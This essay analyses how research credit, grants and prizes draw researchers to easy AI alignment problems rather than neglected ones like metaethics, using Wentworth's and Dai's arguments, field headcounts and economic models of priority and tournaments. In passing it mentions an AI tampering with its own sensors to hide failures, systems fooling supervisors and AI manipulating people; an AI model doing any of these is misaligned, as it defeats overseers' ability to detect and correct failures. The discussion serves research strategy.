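# Designing credit and reward systems that draw researchers to neglected AI alignment problems

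## Research credit and the neglected problems of AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems that may become far more capable than the people who build them. It is part of technical AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines for its purposes as technical work to stop future cognitive systems from having large and unintended bad effects. The review divides that work into about 70 research agendas. Some improve the training of commercial chatbots, and others study the mathematics of idealised agents that nobody has built.

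Alignment researchers, like other researchers, work for credit as well as pay. Credit is the recognition a research community gives for a contribution, and it brings citations, jobs, funding and standing. In most sciences it follows the priority rule, the custom of giving most or all of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. The rule rewards speed, and it depends on colleagues being able to tell when someone has made a discovery. On some alignment problems they can, as when a researcher trains a model, measures a change in its behaviour and publishes the measurement within months. On other problems, a capable person may work for a year and end up with only a better grasp of why the problem is hard.

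A problem is neglected when it receives little effort relative to its importance. If credit steers researchers away from important problems, funders could try to steer them back with prizes, grants, contests or honours. Whether that would work depends on why researchers avoid these problems and whether the problems deserve more attention. Metaethics is a useful test case because some people think the outcome of advanced AI depends on it, and there is no agreed way to check an answer.

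### Metaethics and its place in alignment

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know. For example, metaethicists ask what someone is doing when they say that murder is wrong, rather than whether it is wrong. The introductory essay *What is Metaethics?* uses this example to explain the main division. Cognitivists hold that the speaker states something that can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that the speaker expresses a feeling, much as if they had gasped the word "murder" in disapproval. Error theorists are cognitivists who think that moral claims are meant to state facts but never succeed, which is how atheists view claims about gods. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of how anyone feels about them.

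Even if engineers could give an AI any goal they liked, telling it to do what is good would require some account of what "good" refers to, or at least of how the AI should find out. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argues in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) and the discussion below it that AI designs already contain such accounts, often without their designers noticing. Dai reasons that there is no point in aligning an AI to human values if moral realism is true, because the AI ought to find out the moral facts and follow them, but that an AI designed to follow moral facts could be a disaster if realism is false. A designer who gives no thought to how people should reflect on their values has in effect assumed non-cognitivism, which Dai takes to imply that nobody can be wrong about their values. If people can be wrong, that AI will not help them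 find their mistakes.

These inferences are hasty, since a realist may still treat human values as the best available evidence about the moral facts, and some non-cognitivists make room for moral error. But these minor objections don't undermine Dai's practical advice that anyone who proposes an alignment scheme should explain why it would turn out acceptably under each metaethical position that people now hold.

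The essay's title adapts a rule from cryptography, where experts tell engineers not to invent their own ciphers. As an intern, Dai quickly found a practical attack on a random number generator that someone in another department had designed, which persuaded the designer to give it up. Philosophers can seldom settle a dispute this way, because when they show that a theory has a strange consequence, its defender can accept the consequence and keep the theory. This makes the priority rule hard to apply, since a community must agree that an answer is right before it can agree on who reached it first.

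Writers on alignment also use "metaethics" loosely. Dai uses it to mean the nature of values and morality, which is close to academic usage. Others mean the problem of deciding which ethical system is correct, including who gets a vote and how to count the votes. A commenter on Dai's essay pointed out that academic metaethics is narrower than this. Someone can believe that morality is subjective, which is a metaethical view, without having any opinion on how an AI should learn what people value. A funder who offers money for "metaethics" could therefore receive applications for two quite different kinds of work.

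### How selection favours easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field suffers from the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. Wentworth attributes the problem mainly to selection, which would produce the effect even if everyone involved were honest and diligent.

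Two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field through a training programme or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even where its overseers cannot check. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their claims. After a few months Alice understands her problem well enough to conclude, correctly, that she has no way to make progress on it, and she moves to technical governance. Had she stayed, she might have burned out, or her funders might have noticed the lack of output and stopped paying. Bob has some small results. In Wentworth's view they do nothing for the central difficulties of alignment, but Bob can show them to people, he feels he is making progress, and funders pay him to continue. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but nobody can easily measure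 what either of them has done for human survival.

This could happen quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 newcomers start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one, and at each funding round 80% of the first group and 20% of the second continue. After two rounds, 32 people remain on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one. A prize that doubled the number who start on the hard problem would leave 4 there, while a funder who let half of the original 50 continue at each round would keep 12 or 13. If Wentworth is right about the mechanism, how funders treat researchers without results may matter more than what they offer to attract them.

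Companies select among ideas as well as people. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser's view of the risks rules out racing, while another's can be read generously as permitting it. The company adopts the second view, and the version that spreads among its staff supports racing more strongly than the adviser did.

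Wentworth also describes what he calls flinching. Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices its deepest difficulty: an AI can make a failure undetectable by tampering with its own sensors, so nobody can learn from the failure by trial and error. She wonders whether one could do without trustworthy sensors, sees no place to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, such as that a partial solution is still useful, or by planning to leave the hard part to future AI systems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

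Wentworth is speculating about other people's minds, without data, and he apologises to the people concerned. He assumes that most of the field is under the streetlight and refers doubters to arguments elsewhere. He also grants that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. This matters because selection would drive researchers away from a hard problem in the same way whether it were vital or a dead end, and if it were a dead end, Alice's departure would be a good thing. Experiments on the streetlight effect can show whether people search where it is easiest to look, but not which problems are worth working on.

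Wentworth would mainly change who enters the field and whom they work with, rather than how they are rewarded. He blames recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. He would instead recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can see ways to start on problems where others see none. He would also let them form a community largely separate from the present field, with its own venues, so that their colleagues would encourage progress on the hard problems. His evidence is his own experience, including impressions from one theory conference, but anyone who designs rewards has to take the diagnosis seriously. If people leave a problem because they can't find a way to start on it, a larger prize could help only by attracting different people or by keeping someone on the problem long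 enough to find one.

### When solving a visible problem does harm

Selection explains why easy problems might get too much effort. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai makes the stronger claim that effort on some problems can be worse than useless. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably hold back an AI until the problem was solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI before it is solved. Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree but uses two categories to simplify the argument.

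The argument is that leaders wait to deploy AI until the legible problems look solved, so helping to solve one brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Work on highly legible problems then has low or even negative expected value for preventing catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. Illegible problems can be worked on without bringing deployment forward, and they tend to be neglected because researchers and funders often miss what leaders cannot see.

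Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders will wait to deploy until one legible problem is solved, which will take ten years at the present level of effort. Researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving an equally important illegible problem, so the chance that they solve it before deployment is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If newcomers join the work on the legible problem and it is finished in seven years, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The newcomers have made a safe deployment less likely, although they helped solve a real safety problem. If someone instead makes the illegible problem legible, leaders will wait for that solution too, and the chance of solving it before deployment approaches certainty as long as they keep waiting. This is why Dai remarks that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

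This argument assumes that leaders will wait to deploy until the legible problem is solved. One commenter called this the halt assumption and doubted it, because unsolved alignment problems are plain to see and leaders have not stopped. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the US Department of Defense announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If leaders in the example will deploy in year seven whatever happens, the newcomers' work is essential rather than harmful, because without it the legible problem would still be unsolved and a safe deployment would be impossible. With it, the chance of a safe deployment is 30%.

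Dai responded by limiting the claim to problems that actually hold up deployment. Dai's examples are an AI that announces a wish to exterminate humanity and an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons. This preserves the argument's logic but makes it apply to far fewer problems, because a great deal of alignment work deals with failures that have never delayed a product.

Dai attributes another reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. In Dai's summary, aligning today's models is a legible problem, but it gives researchers the knowledge and skill they need for the less legible problem of aligning much stronger models later. In the example, the newcomers do no net harm if their work also raises the yearly chance of solving the illegible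 problem from 5% to just over 7%. At 8%, the chance of solving it within seven years is 44%, better than the original 40%. Dai doubts that progress on illegible problems depends so strongly on legible work, and asks whether some problems are even less legible than aligning stronger models. Wentworth, commenting on the essay, suspected that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the central example. Nobody in the exchange measured whether work on legible problems helps or hurts with illegible ones, though the reply depends on the answer.

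Who finds a problem legible also matters. A commenter saw the core of Dai's idea in a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris on how to choose what to work on. The commenter thought that many people who study present-day models also believe they are working on problems that executives overlook. If so, they and Dai agree on the principle but disagree about which problems it applies to, or about which ones will become obvious to everyone as AI systems grow stronger.

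The most serious objection for a funder is that some problems are neglected for good reason. Legibility may track importance fairly well, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce talent to unimportant problems. Asked for examples, Dai at first declined to give any, saying that most readers would fail to understand an illegible problem or would dismiss it. Within days, Dai published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the possibility that human morality is largely a product of status games, the corrupting effect of the power that AI might give to people, and the manipulation of people by AI. Dai adds that the philosophical competence of AI systems still seems largely illegible and therefore neglected. But outsiders would have trouble telling an important problem that few people understand from a mere confusion, so a scheme that rewards illegible work would reward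 both.

### Who works on what

By the available counts, few people in AI safety work on foundations, though each count has serious gaps. A 2025 census of AI safety organisations lists about 620 active full-time staff in technical work. Eight of them, or 1.3%, are at groups the compiler classed under agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are. About 120 are in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The census has no category for metaethics. The nearest is value learning, with one institute and three staff.

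The count would have been eighteen instead of eight if the compiler had not marked the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest group in the area, as closed in 2024. With numbers this small, one organisation's change of plan can halve a field. The compiler estimated headcounts from organisations' websites and gave each organisation a single category, so all 40 staff counted at the AI company Anthropic fall under interpretability. One organisation appears twice. Critics also objected that the census leaves out people who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. A philosopher who works on metaethics in a university department is one example.

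Arb Research estimated how many people work on each agenda. It put more than 500 on "iterative alignment", which adjusts models by optimising their outputs and is mostly done by company training teams. It put ten or fewer on most of the theoretical agendas, none of which is metaethics. The figure for iterative alignment alone is close to the census total, so theory's share of the field depends heavily on whether one counts the teams that train commercial products. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write up as a paper. The survey is therefore weakest on less legible work, which is the kind it seems to show is missing.

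A database of 323 events in the history of AI safety, compiled in 2026, shows a falling share for foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and broad thinking about global risks. The category made up 67% of events in 2005–2013, or six of nine, and 6% in 2024–2026, or about five if the percentage refers to the 82 non-financial events recorded for that period. On these figures, the amount of foundational work hardly shrank, and its share fell because the rest of the field grew. The compiler warns that the counts reflect how much was recorded, and that the search covered recent years in far more detail.

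The same database complicates Wentworth's account of funders. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in itemised grants and produced about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field average. Agent foundations had more grant money per paper than the average. Grant-makers who followed output would not produce this pattern. But the grant figures exclude company salaries, and the paper counts come from keyword searches. Interpretability also offers well-defined projects, quick feedback and skills that AI companies pay for, so credit and career prospects could draw people to it with little help from grants.

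### Whether metaethics is neglected

A low headcount shows neglect only if nobody else is doing the work and the work matters. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Dai concedes that people have already put a great deal of effort into metaethics, which makes it less likely that a simple idea capable of winning general agreement remains to be found. Dai is slightly more hopeful about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well.

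The gap may lie between philosophy and alignment research. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that gives people no good reason to trust them. Philosophers have studied these arguments steadily for two decades. Dale and Saad report that the alignment literature had not discussed them, although they bear directly on whether an AI should adopt the values people happen to have. Bringing existing results into alignment research calls for a different incentive from exploring a new question, because the priority rule gives little credit for applying a result someone else discovered.

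Alignment research may neglect values more than one set of figures suggests. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, compared with 29 for goals that generalise wrongly to new situations and 26 for systems that could fool their supervisors. But the values label is broad. In the main review, it also covers sparse coding and activation engineering, two techniques for finding and adjusting features inside a neural network. These might one day help to install values in a machine, but researchers can use them without any view about what values are.

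The main argument for delaying the work is that a suitable AI could do it later. An AI is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and one of Dai's critics suggested that with a corrigible AI most of the philosophical problems could wait. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Dai, makes the argument more fully. It considers an AI that receives a single command, to maximise ethical goodness, and carries it out as the user meant it. If asked a moment later, the user would agree that "goodness" might include considerations they had not thought of, but would deny that it gives special weight to their friends or would change if power corrupted them. These answers are part of what the user meant by the command, so an AI at least as good at ethics as its user could do the thinking that philosophers would otherwise have to finish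 beforehand.

The essay leaves several ways for this to go wrong. The user may be selfish, malicious or short-sighted, or may be decent but hold a somewhat different view of ethics from everyone else. Weaker AI systems may also have already talked people into something crazy, so that the user sincerely intends a terrible command. Dai's critic acknowledged that corrigibility has a related weakness, because public pressure can make the people correcting the AI replace right answers with wrong ones. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the further concern that corrigibility may itself conflict with competence, because an AI that reasons well about philosophy has some reason to question correction by people who do not.

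The case for waiting is good if the rest of alignment is solved first. Even then, people who cannot tell a right answer in metaethics from a wrong one will have the same difficulty when the answer comes from a machine. They could trust the machine's reasoning in general, but somebody would first have to find out what good philosophical reasoning looks like, which is the question Dai wanted people to work on.

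Few people work on metaphilosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai lists the reasons people gave in private for working on other things. One expected the first aligned AI to lead quickly to uploaded human minds, which could then settle the philosophy. Another had an unpublished idea that seemed sure to work but no time to write it up. A third kept the subject at the back of their mind. A fourth agreed that it was important and too neglected, but had a comparative advantage in making AI systems follow their users' intent.

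A reward would have to persuade that fourth person, and money might not be enough. In a comment under *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands*, Will Aldred wrote that moving into metaphilosophy takes agency, financial stability and "a disregard for status". A grant can provide financial stability, but status comes from colleagues, most of whom are working on other problems.

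## Models of how credit for being first spreads researchers across problems

Once a scientist publishes a result, anyone may use it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1957 that this leaves scientists with one property right in a discovery, recognition from others for their part in it. Stein (2024), in *Incentives in Science*, quotes the passage and mentions Merton's later collection of 264 cases in which several people made the same discovery.

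Merton wanted to explain why otherwise dignified scientists fight so bitterly over who was first. According to Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021), his explanation was that scientists see a discovery as the property of the first person to make it, so anyone else who takes the credit looks like a thief. Bystanders who think the wrong person got the credit often protest too. The reward for being first may be a Nobel Prize, election to an academy, or having a theorem named after the discoverer.

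Merton studied the quarrels that follow a discovery. Philosophers and economists have since asked how the priority rule affects what scientists choose to work on.

### How the priority rule can divide labour

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography gives a chemist a better chance than guesswork with toy models. If every chemist picks the better method, they all fail if crystallography doesn't work on this molecule. A planner would have some of them build models instead. Kitcher shows that even chemists who care only about winning a prize can come close to the division a planner would choose.

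Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has the same chance of winning the prize. If *n* people use a method and it succeeds with probability *p(n)*, each of them wins with probability *p(n)/n*. This probability falls as more people use the method, until someone would do better by switching to the other.

In one version, a method with *n* workers has a *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)) chance of success, where *p* is its chance with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as workers are added. When *k* is large, selfish chemists divide themselves roughly in proportion to each method's *p*. Suppose there are 30 chemists, *p* is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model building, *k* is 0.5 for both, and at most one method can work. With everyone on crystallography, the community has a 60% chance of success. Selfish chemists would split 20 to 10, which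 raises the chance to just under 90%. The best split, 16 to 14, adds less than 0.2 percentage points to that.

The result is worse if a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose, following Kitcher's S-shaped curve, that each method reaches its full promise with ten people and that one person alone achieves very little. If all 30 chemists are working on crystallography, each has a 2% chance of the prize, and one who left to build models would have less than 1%. Nobody leaves, although a 20 to 10 split would be stable if they could reach it. But if three chemists left together, each would have a chance of about 2.2%, and others would then gain by joining them. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. For a neglected problem, this suggests funding a team rather than trying to attract individuals one at a time.

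Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, extends the argument to research programmes and the priority rule. The rule rewards achievement rather than effort or talent, and Strevens argues that it makes sense to ignore later successes that add little benefit for society. Rewarding a second discovery of the same fact would then keep people in crowded programmes where they are unlikely to add anything.

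Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes that findings will replicate, while the rule discourages anyone from checking whether they do. The objection matters even more where no experiment can settle a question. If two philosophers reach the same conclusion by independent routes, the second gives everyone a reason to trust the first, but would get no credit under the priority rule.

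### Ten researchers and two problems

Kitcher's formula also applies to a choice between problems. Suppose ten equally able researchers each choose between problems A and B. Each person working on A has a 0.3 chance of solving it, and a solution is worth 1. For B, the chance is 0.05 and a solution is worth 5. The researchers work independently, so the chance that at least one of *n* people solves the problem is 1 − 0.7ⁿ for A and 1 − 0.95ⁿ for B. Credit equals the value of the solution, and for now judges always recognise a correct solution. Each person's expected credit is the problem's credit times the chance that anyone solves it, divided by the number of people working on it.

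| People on A | People on B | Expected credit each on A | Expected credit each on B | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.097 | – | 0.97 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.190 | 0.221 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.255 | 0.210 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 10 | – | 0.201 | 2.01 |

Three researchers choose A and seven choose B. Nobody gains by moving, since a person who left A would get 0.210 instead of 0.219, and one who left B would get 0.190 instead of 0.215. The total would be highest with two on A and eight on B, so credit draws one person too many to A, which lowers the total by about 1%.

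The third person on A raises the expected value of work there by only 0.147 but expects credit of 0.219. The difference comes out of the other two people's shares, which fall from 0.255 to 0.219 each. The same researcher would have added 0.175 as the eighth person on B, but people choose problems by their own expected share of credit rather than by how much they add to the total.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show in *On the Direction of Innovation* that this kind of crowding can be much more serious. They assume that innovators receive the full social value of what they discover, which removes the usual explanation for bad choices of research topic. Competition still draws too many researchers into "hot" areas, those with the highest expected return per researcher. A problem can be hot because it is valuable or easy. In the example, A is slightly hotter than B because the first person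 to work on it expects a return of 0.3 rather than 0.25, even though a solution to B is worth five times as much.

Researchers also hurry to solve problems that could wait. Hopenhayn and Squintani consider two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher working alone solves either problem with chance 3/8, and two working together solve it with chance 1/2. If there is only one period, the expected total is 1.5 whether both work on the valuable problem or they split up. With a second period, splitting up first is better, at 2.55 against 2.50, because both can work on the valuable problem next if it is still open. Yet if one researcher starts on the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining in and only 0.90 from taking the lesser problem, so both rush to the valuable one. A researcher who leaves a good problem for later shares the benefit with the other researcher,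 and with many researchers almost all of it goes to other people.

A third loss arises when changing topics is expensive. When someone solves a problem, everyone else working on it must pay to move to another, and the winner has no reason to take this into account. Hopenhayn and Squintani made a rough calculation using estimates of patent values, a few of which are far higher than the rest. When each move costs one million, competition achieves about 28% of the value that a planner could. As the cost approaches zero, the figure falls to 17%. But if moving costs exactly nothing, their model has no loss at all, because it is then best for everyone to work through the problems together, starting with the most valuable. Because the result jumps at zero, it gives little guidance about the size of the loss, and nobody has estimated a similar distribution for alignment problems.

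Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the distortion arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner would hire researchers only as long as each added enough to justify the cost, and would consider what the problem would be worth if it stayed open. A funder can partly imitate this by giving one team responsibility for a problem. Subsidies and prizes can also help when they favour work with low returns, as they have with drugs for rare diseases. But Hopenhayn and Squintani warn that some prizes and academic career concerns may worsen the distortion by drawing researchers towards a few high-profile breakthroughs.

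Another weakness of prizes is that the committee usually sees only what people have submitted. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards easy but less valuable inventions, and that a policy to correct this must take account of inventions that firms could have made but did not. To know that an entrant chose too easy a problem, a prize committee would need its own view of the alternatives.

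### Who enters a race

The ten researchers had to work on one problem or the other. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, let scientists stay with their ordinary work instead. Scientists differ in what the paper calls scientific capital, which covers ability as well as money, equipment and contacts. A scientist with capital *h* who enters the race for a big problem expects

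(*V* − *xd*) × *h*/*H* − *F*,

where *V* is the reward for solving it first, *d* its difficulty, and *x* the value of the ordinary work given up per unit of capital and time. *H* is the total capital of everyone in the race. *F* is the fixed cost of entry, such as the time it takes to learn new techniques.

In their example, three linguists could try to decode symbols from an Australian cave. A senior scholar has capital of 10, a mid-career colleague 5 and a junior researcher 4. The reward is 20, the difficulty 5, the value of ordinary work 1 and the cost of entry 4. If the senior and mid-career researchers enter, they expect gains of 6 and 1. The junior researcher stays out because joining them would bring an expected loss of 0.84. It would also be stable for only the senior and junior researchers to enter, but Bergstrom and colleagues prove that the outcome most robust to mistakes is the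 one in which those with the most capital enter. They therefore predict that only top scientists will pursue a big new problem.

A funder could bring in the junior researcher by raising the reward from 20 to 24. The other two would then expect the same gains as before, and the expected time to a solution would fall by about a fifth. The funder could instead cut the cost of entry from 4 to about 3.1. Grants that pay people while they learn a subject reduce this cost, which may be high in metaethics because an alignment researcher has to learn a good deal of philosophy before contributing anything.

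Credit for being first can draw too many researchers to a problem or too few. Scientists consider how likely they are to be first, and part of that chance comes at their rivals' expense, but society benefits only from getting the answer sooner. Bergstrom and colleagues also allow a problem's prestige to differ from its value to society, so a prestigious problem may attract many researchers while a more useful one attracts none.

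Publishing partial results can make this worse. In another of their examples, two microbiologists study how a bacterium spread from songbirds to poultry. The first stage, finding the mutations responsible, has a reward of 60, and the second, working out how they act, has a reward of 30. Both researchers enter the first stage, and whoever finishes it publishes at once. If the second stage costs 5 to enter, both continue, but if it costs 6, the weaker one drops out. If journals accepted only a complete solution, both would stay to the end, and the expected time to a full answer would be 2.31 instead of 2.44.

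Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that society is better off without early publication in this case, but the costs they state don't seem to support that. The faster answer adds a benefit of about 1 unit, while the weaker researcher's extra work costs about 9. Raising the reward for the second stage from 30 to 31 would be a better way to gain speed than secrecy. It would keep both researchers in the race, and with partial results still public, the expected time would fall to 1.88. A field that wants researchers to stay for the hard part of a problem can offer a larger reward for that part.

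### When judges miss a correct answer

Kitcher assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, but not for metaethics. Suppose that in the example of ten researchers, judges recognise a correct answer to B only one time in five. The expected credit for solving B falls from 5 to 1, the same as for A, and A is much easier. All ten researchers choose A and expect 0.097 each, while one who switched to B alone would expect 0.05. The total expected value falls from 2.17 to 0.97, a loss of more than half, compared with about 1% from crowding.

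Recognition probability can therefore matter as much as the size of a prize. Researchers who care only about expected credit respond to the product of the two, and this effect is more complicated but still present in models of prizes that include risk and effort. If judges still recognise only one correct answer in five, a prize of 25 for B produces the same split of three and seven as a prize of 5 with perfect judges. Smaller changes may have no effect. With a prize of 5, nobody moves to B until the recognition probability passes 39%, so a funder who raised it from 20% to 35% would see no result and might wrongly give up.

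The two remedies have the same effect on researchers' choices but produce different total expected value. With a prize of 25 and judges who recognise one in five correct answers, the seven people on B have a 30% chance of solving it, but only a 6% chance of solving it and having the answer recognised. If an unrecognised answer is worth nothing, the total expected value is 0.96, slightly less than when everyone worked on A. A prize of 15 would put four people on B and raise the total to 1.07, the most that ten people can achieve with these judges. Perfect recognition with the original prize gives a total of 2.17. These figures leave out false positives. Judges who reward persuasive wrong answers would draw people to B to produce more of them.

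Rubin and Schneider argue that no central authority awards credit for discoveries. Individual scientists credit whoever they first connect with a discovery, and prestige builds up from these separate decisions. Their example is a flaw in a proof John von Neumann published in 1932, which seemed to rule out any deterministic theory underlying quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann found the flaw in 1935, but almost nobody noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, after other physicists had developed a deterministic theory of this kind, and he got the prestige.

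Rubin and Schneider simulated how credit spreads through networks of 100 scientists. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time, and the others, one by one, credit whichever discoverer the news reaches them from. A discoverer credited by two-thirds of the network wins. Older members had more connections and won more often. In a version with an established social group and one that had joined the field later, members of the established group won 42.3% of contests against the newcomers, lost 16.7% and tied the rest. The gap was not due to merit, since the discoveries were identical. Rubin and Schneider argue that such differences can also lead researchers to depart from the best division of labour. If recognition depends on connections, a philosopher from outside alignment research may expect less credit than an insider for the same answer.

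### Where alignment departs from the models

All these models rest on simplifying assumptions. Some are harmless here, such as the assumption that the loser of a race gets no credit, when real losers get part of it. Four others affect what the models imply for alignment.

The example assumes that researchers know the odds. Kitcher defends this assumption as a tidy version of the rough judgements scientists make, such as that too many people are using a method. But on a problem like metaethics, nobody knows whether any amount of work would produce an answer that others accept. Mistakes about the odds have large effects. If the ten researchers believed that each person's chance of solving B was 2% instead of 5%, only one would choose it, even with perfect judges. People learn the real odds partly by trying. A researcher who spends a year showing that an approach fails saves others the trouble,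 but the priority rule gives little credit for that.

The models also assume that everyone agrees on what a solution is worth. Alignment researchers disagree about whether some solutions do any good. If Dai is right that solving legible problems can lead to dangerous deployments sooner, solving A may have negative value and still earn credit of 1. The best allocation would then be ten people on B, but three would still choose A for the credit. A funder who set rewards to match the values in the example would be taking a side in that dispute.

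Treating the problems as separate is also a simplification, because the value of solving one can depend on solving another. For example, a correct theory of value is of little use to engineers who cannot make an AI follow any goal reliably. If solving B is worth 5 only when someone also solves A, the best split is five researchers on each problem instead of two on A and eight on B. Researchers who choose B for its large reward may then leave too few people on A. Work on one problem can also teach skills that help with another, as Christiano argued about training today's models. Bergstrom and colleagues list related problems among the questions their model leaves open.

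Finally, the models mostly assume that researchers are self-interested, but many are only partly so. Stein describes a 2004 study in which Stern found that biology postdocs with several job offers would accept about 20% less pay for more scientific freedom. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they want to prevent a catastrophe. Kitcher notes that stubbornness and loyalty can also keep people working on an unpopular idea, as when the geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s even though physics seemed to rule it out.

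Good intentions alone do not spread researchers across problems, since Kitcher's high-minded chemists all chose the same method. A researcher who wants to do the most good has to consider what one more person would add to each problem, given what others are doing. In the example, one of the three people on A would then move to B for less credit, which gives the best allocation. This works only if that person's beliefs about B are roughly right. Someone who thinks that metaethics is a confusion, or that a future AI will settle it, will stay on A for unselfish reasons, and a prize for B will not change how valuable they think B is.

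## Models of prizes, tournaments and risk-taking

Kitcher's model assumes that chemists choose which method to use, but that they all work equally hard and value a small chance of a large reward as much as a steady income with the same average. Real researchers can slack off, and most dislike gambling with their livelihoods. Economists have studied both problems, mostly by asking how employers should pay people whose effort they cannot see.

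### Paying by rank

A tournament is a contest in which rewards depend on rank among the entrants and not on an absolute standard. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how a tournament motivates people. Two workers each choose how much to invest in their skills. Each one's output is that investment plus luck, and whoever produces more gets the larger of two fixed prizes, however narrow the win. Each worker invests until

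*C*′(*μ*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0),

where *μ* is the investment, *C*′(*μ*) is the cost of a little more of it, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the prizes. The term *g*(0) measures how often a slight advantage would decide the contest. Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, while their overall level only affects whether people want to enter. If workers don't mind risk, the right gap produces the same investment as paying them the full value of their output.

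The gap between the prizes must grow with the amount of luck. Suppose a unit of output is worth 1, an investment of *μ* costs *μ*²/2, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best prizes are then about 1.89 and 0.11. If the standard deviation doubles, so must the gap, and the prizes become 2.77 and −0.77, meaning the loser has to pay. A funder who cannot charge losers would have to offer the winner 3.54 for two entries worth 2 in total. Random mistakes by judges have the same effect as luck, so a contest in metaethics could be an expensive way to buy effort.

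Employers still use tournaments because rank is often easier to observe than output. Lazear and Rosen point out that firms typically pay salespeople by what they sell but make executives compete for promotion. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, without a matching jump in skill, because the president's salary motivates everyone who hopes to get the job. Ranking also cancels errors that affect all contestants equally, such as when a supervisor judges everyone too harshly.

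Judges who cannot say whether a theory of value is correct might still agree that one paper is better than another. But the worst judging errors in philosophy may not affect all entrants equally, since judges who share a fashionable view will favour its defenders. A tournament also produces a winner even when every entry is worthless.

Lazear and Rosen also consider a contest against a fixed standard, which resembles an inducement prize. It can motivate people as well as a contest between rivals, and the outcome depends less on luck because a rival's good fortune doesn't affect it. However, someone must be able to tell whether an entry meets the standard.

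Workers who dislike risk sometimes prefer a tournament to payment by output. In one set of calculations, at one level of luck, people with an outside income of 100 preferred the tournament and people with an outside income of 25 preferred payment by output. A contest on a neglected problem may therefore appeal most to people who could already afford to work on it.

### How many people should enter

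Sponsors often cannot buy research through an ordinary contract, because they cannot see how hard researchers work and a court could not verify the results. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, shows that a sponsor can solve both problems by promising a fixed prize for the best entry. But letting everyone enter is a mistake, because each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants rises.

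An example shows why. Suppose a sponsor offers a prize of 100, and each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Each entrant also pays 5 to learn the subject. With two entrants, each spends 25 on effort. With four, each spends only 18.75, but the total rises from 50 to 75. The sponsor could also get a total of 75 from two entrants by raising the prize to 150. Each would then expect a profit of 32.5, which the sponsor could recover by charging for entry, making the net cost 85. With four entrants and a prize of 100, the sponsor could recover only 1.25 from each, making the net cost 95. The difference of 10 is what the two extra entrants spend on learning the subject.

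Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, argue on similar grounds that two contestants are best for a large class of research tournaments. They propose auctioning the places under rules designed to select the most capable entrants.

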